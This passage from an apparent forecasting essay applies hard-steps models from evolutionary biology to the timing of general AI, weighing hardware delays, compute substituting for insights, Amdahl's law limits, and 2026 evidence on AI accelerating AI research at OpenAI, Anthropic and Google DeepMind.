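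### If one step is easy, the others may be too

In the basic model, finding one insight quickly is no evidence of how hard the next one is. Davidson gives examples of goals for which this is reasonable: finding a unified theory of physics, putting a person on Mars and constructing a building more than a kilometre tall. The missing insights in AI are probably more closely related, since many of the same people are looking for them with similar tools.

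Suppose that three insights have to come in sequence, that the expected time for each is equally likely to be 3 years or 30, and that the first arrives after two years. If all three have the same expected time, there is now an 85% chance that it is 3 years, and a 72% chance that the other two insights will arrive within the next ten years. If the expected times are independent, that second chance is only 33%.

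Shared difficulty also affects when we should expect general AI to arrive, given that it arrives soon. Consider a sceptic who is 99% sure that three missing insights would take an average of 1,000 years each, and gives a 1% chance that they would take an average of only one year each. The chance of finding all three within ten years is about one in six million if the insights are hard, but success is almost certain if they are easy. So if general AI arrives within ten years, the insights were almost certainly easy. It would then arrive after about three years on average, instead of the seven and a half years we would expect for three hard steps.

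In this example, the even-spacing result would be a good guide to an early success only if the sceptic assigned the easy case a probability far below one in six million. Very few people can justify that much confidence about the difficulty of undiscovered ideas. Carter could appeal to the observation selection effect to avoid this problem, but the sceptic can't.

### Waiting for hardware

Hanson's four kinds of step also help sort AI's past advances, although many of those advances involved more than one kind of wait.

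| Kind of step | Example from AI | What the wait depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Try-try | Finding a design that scaled better than the LSTM | Someone trying the right design |
| Delay | Scaling up the transformer between 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022 | Construction, engineering and money |
| Enabling | Large neural networks trained with backpropagation | Faster chips and more data |
| Try-once | No clear example | |

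Researchers can nearly always try again, so try-once steps are hard to find in the history of AI. Even a funding cut or an idea's unpopularity only delays the search.

Delays can change a forecast considerably. Suppose two insights are missing and each takes five years to find on average. The chance of finding both within ten years is 59%. If developers also need three years to scale up each insight before they can move on, the delays take up six of the ten years, and the chance of finishing falls to 19%.

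Neural networks are the best example of an enabling step. Backpropagation had been widely known for 26 years when AlexNet showed in 2012 how well it could work with graphics chips and many labelled images. Similarly, reinforcement learning became useful for language models only once they were good enough to learn from it.

Hanson's 1998 essay describes something similar in evolution. A hard step may happen in a population too small to leave fossils, and its potential may not be realized until the environment changes. The rapid spread of animals about 600 million years ago coincided with the breakup of a supercontinent and the end of a severe ice age. Hanson therefore suggested treating this spread as a double step, one biological and one environmental.

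When a success needs both an idea and suitable hardware, whichever arrives later sets its date. If the hardware came last, the date reflects the price of computing and gives only an upper limit on how long the idea took to find. Several old ideas may succeed at about the same time because they all needed the same hardware. In these cases, the spacing of visible breakthroughs is a poor guide to how hard the ideas were to find.

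Mills and colleagues claim that the evolution of life was also delayed until conditions were suitable. Such claims are easier to test for neural networks. We can't repeat the early history of life with more oxygen, but researchers can run an old algorithm on new hardware, or give a new algorithm only as much computing power as people could once afford. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage shrinks at small scales, which suggests that someone who invented it in the 1990s might not have noticed how good it was.

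Carter's reply that living things produced the oxygen also has a parallel in AI, since the hardware needed for the next step may depend on earlier insights. Graphics chips were first developed for video games, outside AI research, but AI companies now pay for much of the growth in computing power, with money that earlier AI advances helped to attract.

A history of mostly delays and enabling steps would resemble the "long fuse" model of evolution. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) describes this as a series of likely steps that each take substantial time and lead slowly, but almost inevitably, to the result. Under this model, small stars would be the best places for intelligence to evolve, because they last longer. General AI would likewise depend mainly on whether research and investment continued long enough.

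### Are the steps ahead of us short?

Hanson's view in the Overcoming Bias post is that only short delays and try-once steps remain ahead of humanity. The goal there is a civilisation that expands far enough for others to see it, not general AI. Hanson expects that if humanity reaches this goal, it will probably do so in far less than a million years, whereas the major changes in the history of life were typically hundreds of millions of years apart. Another hard step would therefore take too long. Hanson also doesn't think any outside condition still has to change.

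This reasoning doesn't rule out long waits on a human timescale. A hundred insights that took 1,000 years each would take 100,000 years in total, which is short compared with the history of life, but an AI forecaster would regard each of those insights as extremely hard.

The argument also assumes that any expansion will happen soon, so it can't show that no slow steps remain. In their model of alien civilisations, Hanson and colleagues explicitly assume that any future obstacles are try-once steps or short delays, and they say that others could redo the calculations with hard steps or long delays.

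One reader of Hanson's post proposed another kind of step, avoiding a disaster with a low chance of happening each year, such as a nuclear war that destroys civilisation. The longer the other steps take, the less likely a civilisation is to pass this one. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of avoiding disaster is 74% over 30 years and 37% over 100. If such a disaster also ended AI research for good, it would close the window for general AI at an unknown time, just as a permanent ban would.

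### When more computing power can replace an insight

A hard-steps model assumes that an insight has either happened or not. This assumption is doubtful when developers can get the same result without the insight by using more computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at the scale of 2023, an LSTM would have needed about 352 times as much computing power as a transformer to match its performance. If the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, it increases 352-fold in a little over four years. At that rate, even if nobody had invented the transformer, developers could in principle have reached the same performance about four years later.

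The same calculation works for smaller improvements. At fourfold growth, making training ten times as efficient is equivalent to 20 months of growth, and making it 1.2 times as efficient is equivalent to about seven weeks.

If growing computing power will soon make an insight unnecessary, the lack of that insight cannot delay progress for long. Suppose an insight would take 50 years to find on average, but more computing power can replace it after 4.2 years. The average wait is then about four years, and in 92% of cases the computing power arrives first. The hard try-try step has become close to a fixed delay, so even spacing no longer applies to it.

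This depends on how fast computing power grows. At 1.5-fold growth per year, a 352-fold increase would take over 14 years. If growth stopped before then, developers would have to wait for the insight. A step that is easy while companies are rapidly expanding their data centres can therefore become hard when they stop.

Replacing some insights with computation may also take more computing power than is available. In principle, engineers could simulate evolution without understanding intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of computing progress at the usual pace. Other insights may be impossible to replace with computation. For example, a system that has no method for learning from new experience after training may still lack one when it is made larger.

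*Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* calls the division of evolutionary steps into easy and hard "both abstract and binary". That criticism applies even more to AI, where an insight can be anything from a minor efficiency gain to a strict requirement. The hard-steps model is useful only for insights that are strictly required, or nearly so. A forecaster using the model should therefore explain both why an insight is hard to find and why more computing power couldn't replace it.

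### Insights are seldom lost

Carter's assumption that completed steps stay complete fits research better than it fits evolution. A species can die out and take an innovation with it, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall showed that such losses can make hard steps cluster together. But a published method survives in many copies, even when hardly anyone uses it. Neural networks were unpopular for long periods, but researchers who returned to them did not have to invent them again.

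We can work out how much this permanence is worth. Suppose that n insights have to come in sequence, each at rate r, and that disasters occur at rate c and send researchers back to the beginning. The expected time to finish is

((1 + c/r)^n − 1) / c

If each insight takes 10 years on average, and a disaster erases all progress every 20 years on average, the expected time to reach three insights is 47.5 years instead of 30. For ten insights, it is more than 1,100 years instead of 100. Researchers can complete a long chain of insights partly because they can keep what they have found.

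Secrecy is a more realistic problem than losing insights. If a company keeps an insight to itself, other companies may have to spend years rediscovering it, which slows the field. But the company that has the insight can move on to the next step, so the sequence of steps does not start over.

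## What changes when AI does the research?

An insight that leads to better AI can also help researchers find the next insight. Completing one step then raises the rates of the remaining steps.

If AI multiplies the rate of every remaining step by the same factor, the expected wait is divided by that factor. Suppose general AI needs three insights, one after another, and each would take 10 years on average at today's speed. If research immediately became three times as fast, the average total wait would fall from 30 years to 10, and the total would still follow an Erlang distribution.

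If research speed instead triples each time an insight arrives, the three waits average 10, 3.3 and 1.1 years, or about 14 years in total:

| | Constant speed | Speed triples with each insight |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 30 years | 14 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 1.4% | 14% |
| Chance within 10 years | 8% | 42% |
| Chance within 20 years | 32% | 77% |

Most of the 14 years is spent waiting for the first insight. More missing insights would hardly change the forecast, since even an endless series of them would take only 15 years on average. If research accelerates this way, the time to the next insight matters more to a forecast than the number of insights missing.

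The order of the steps now matters too. Suppose that, at today's speed, one of the three insights would take 24 years on average and the other two would take three years each. At constant speed, the average total is 30 years in any order. If each insight triples the speed of research, the total is about 25 years when the slow one comes first, but less than seven when it comes last. So if only one difficult problem remains, the time to general AI depends on whether AI can become a much better researcher before anyone solves it.

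Hard steps stay about evenly spaced even if research speed triples after each one. If three insights would each take 1,000 years on average at today's speed, the tripling makes it 27 times as likely that all three arrive within ten years. But the last would still take 111 years on average, so all three are still hard, and in the rare cases where they all arrive within ten years, the gaps between them are about equal. Gaps that shrink steadily are a sign that the later steps aren't hard.

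AI can also become a better researcher without any new insight if companies train larger models. Research then speeds up even while no step is completed, so effort time is a better measure than calendar time.

### What faster thinking can't shorten

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, states that speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part took. If half the time for a step goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up, even instant thinking would only halve the wait. The table shows how much faster a step becomes when AI speeds up everything except the experiments:

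| Share of time spent on experiments | Rest 3 times as fast | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

If experiments take up half of the first ten-year wait in the tripling example and don't get faster, the three waits average 10, 6.7 and 5.6 years, for a total of 22 years instead of 14. Each later insight still takes at least five years on average, so the number of missing insights matters again.

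The best-known dispute about this limit concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach certain milestones with no help from AI and no increase in computing power. Their median estimates were 3.4 years to get from AI that matches the best engineers at coding to AI that can do the best human researcher's job, another 19 years to AI vastly better than that researcher, and another 95 years to superintelligence, a much higher target than general AI. They also estimated that AI would make research 5, 25 and 250 times as fast at the start of these three stages. At those speeds, the 117 years of research would take less than two.

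The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such large speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every part of research. For research to go 250 times as fast, the parts that AI can't speed up must have taken less than 0.4% of the original time. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of this work will probably be harder to automate than the rest.

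The forecasters had anticipated this objection by imagining an AI that is no faster at carrying out experiments but far better at choosing them. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to double for a fixed set of experiments. This AI could exceed that limit because researchers would need fewer experiments. The essay replies that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire late. It adds that progress depends on many activities, and better choices can't make up for slowness in all of them.

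In the discussion that followed, one commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed. Mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times as fast, even though it also involves many kinds of work. The variety of tasks therefore does not by itself limit the speed-up if AI can do all of them, and a convincing objection would have to be about the computing power that experiments need. The essay's author conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on misunderstanding the milestones. The forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" would be competitive with the best experts at nearly everything except vision, so few human tasks would be left to slow it down.

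How much computing power limits research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Under the formula, a hundred times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress 12.6 times as fast, and the possible speed-up has no upper limit. If half the time instead goes to a fixed list of experiments, the same increase in labour less than doubles the pace. The two models are hard to tell apart while AI's contribution is small. For example, tripling labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8 under the formula and 1.5 with the fixed list.

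### Hundreds of mathematics problems at once

Mathematics shows what can happen when research hardly depends on experiments. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

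More famous problems were solved within weeks. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, and AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but Patel reports that a model has since solved a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

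A single cause, a better AI model, raised the solution rates for hundreds of unrelated problems at once in OpenAI's batch. Luck on separate problems can't explain so many solutions. If people normally solved 2% of such problems each year, they would solve about 80 of the 4,000 in a year and need more than four years to reach 372. A forecaster who treated each problem's difficulty as independent, as Davidson's 2021 model does for the goals on the way to general AI, would have considered such a batch almost impossible.

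But the model made no reported progress on about 91% of the problems, so the rates did not all rise by the same amount. If general AI needs three particular insights, and such a model has an independent 9% chance of finding each, its chance of finding all three is about 0.07%. That is probably too pessimistic, because most problems got only one prompt and later attempts succeeded on harder ones. Still, a model can solve hundreds of problems without finding a particular insight that general AI needs.

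Missing insights in AI also differ from open conjectures. A conjecture specifies exactly what to prove, and a computer can check the proof. A researcher trying to make models learn continuously has to decide what would count as success and then run experiments, perhaps large ones. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

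Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and may not need it for AI research either. Mathematicians value theories more than long lists of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patel thinks they can find many such methods by persistently combining known ideas, which is what current AI does best. His example is the transformer, whose central mechanism was already known.

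Another critic, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can improve on without cheating. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters a video game it has never played. He adds that methods developed for one measure often help with others, as the transformer did.

This reply is convincing for improvements that show up gradually in such measures, but weaker for an insight that helps only when several parts are in place or when a model is very large. AI could make thousands of measurable improvements without making that insight any easier to find.

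### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI has published a record of one of these measures, the pretraining loss of its models. Pachocki (2026) reported it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, then average the results, so better predictions give a lower loss.

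GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could come in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027.

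METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from the company's own code. The lines meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months.

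Progress has been less even than the earlier line makes it look. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A few months of rapid improvement after a long plateau could mean that research has become permanently faster, or that several delayed improvements arrived together.

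gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong, argues for the second explanation. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may simply have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human work and used computing power it already had. In the terms of the hard-steps model, a delay ended and no rates rose.

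The comparison may also be distorted because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the figures don't correct for this, longer tokens may have made the earlier line too flat by hiding some progress. That would exaggerate the factor of seven, but it wouldn't by itself explain the steep fall in 2026.

A faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point and adds Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that the abilities of models with public weights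 would still have improved about half as fast if the loss had stayed the same.

The indexes that combine many benchmarks show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much the fall in loss matters in practice.

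### The evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR studied AI's effect on research more directly during three months inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

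AI's share of the work does not fully explain a doubling of research speed. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. If AI did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI must also have sped up the work that people led, or something else must have contributed.

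Tadepalli suggests that increased computing power explains part of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. AI might still have prompted the extra spending, but the distinction matters for forecasts because companies can't increase that spending forever.

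In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may just have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but each company sped up only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none. If nostalgebraist is right, a single insight made AI improve faster but didn't make the next insight quicker to find.

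Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training compute kept growing at the old rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too, but not against the possibility that experiments will limit progress at several times today's pace. The numbers above support this reading. Suppose AI alone made research 1.8 times as fast. If experiments originally took half the research time and AI couldn't speed them up or reduce their number, everything else would have to be nine times as fast. If they took a quarter, the rest would have to be only about 2.5 times as fast.

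Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's capability index was rising steadily, and it credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

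On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI helping to design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. The lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI's contribution may have grown in those weeks, but a faster release schedule doesn't show that progress per year has increased. The October account is still the better evidence about the lab's pace of research because it included measurements, which the November account lacked.

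### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Major reasons for the change included the advances in mathematics, the speed-up at Anthropic, and a sharp rise in researchers' use of AI at OpenAI.

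Patel's forecast doesn't require today's systems to be close to general AI. He says they are worse than people at almost everything and can't do his video editor's work. He expects AI that is good specifically at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He expects many of the missing abilities to come from that progress.

Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, doubts that this feedback loop would be strong enough. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he describes a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data that AI didn't generate. AI would have to make many successive tenfold improvements in how efficiently it uses them before the gains ran out. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

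The disagreement is therefore more about how much faster the missing insights can be found with limited resources than about how many there are. If the remaining insights would take 30 years at today's speed, research would have to be ten times as fast on average to get them within three. According to Tadepalli's formula, that takes 66 times as much research labour if computing power for experiments doesn't increase. If a fixed list of experiments accounts for even a fifth of the 30 years, no amount of labour would be enough, because the experiments alone would take six years.

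Erdil's position fits the evidence so far, since a doubling of speed at one company is much less than a sustained tenfold increase. But he has to explain why AI that proves famous theorems wouldn't also find ways to do research with fewer experiments. Patel has to explain why success on precisely stated problems should carry over to problems that nobody has yet stated well.

### Recognising a remaining hard step

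If AI raises all the rates together, unrelated gaps such as poor memory and inefficient learning should close at about the same time, and comparable advances should come at shorter intervals. If a hard step remains, most measures will improve quickly while one important ability hardly changes.

Faster research makes a failure to solve a problem more informative. Suppose that without AI's help, solving continual learning would take an average of either 5 or 100 years, with both equally likely. After two years without a solution, the chance that the 100-year case is true rises from 50% to 59%. If AI makes research on every problem five times as fast, two years without a solution raise that chance to 87%.

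A lack of experiments could produce the same pattern, and giving researchers more computing power would help test this. If progress on the stubborn problem then speeds up, the lack of experiments was probably holding it back. If neither more computing power nor better AI researchers help, a missing idea becomes the more likely explanation.

OpenAI's loss record will provide another test. If gw is right about the backlog, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI runs out of delayed improvements. If it continues at the 2026 pace without a matching acceleration in computing power, AI's contribution becomes a better explanation. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* proposes tracking how much AI helps with each kind of research task. Modest help with a widening range of tasks would support a common rise in rates, while large gains confined to the same few tasks would suggest a bottleneck.

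Video games could directly test AI's ability to learn. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store. If it still needs far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar game, efficient learning may be a remaining hard step. A rapid fall in the practice it needs while its other abilities improve would support Patel's view that faster AI research will close this gap too.
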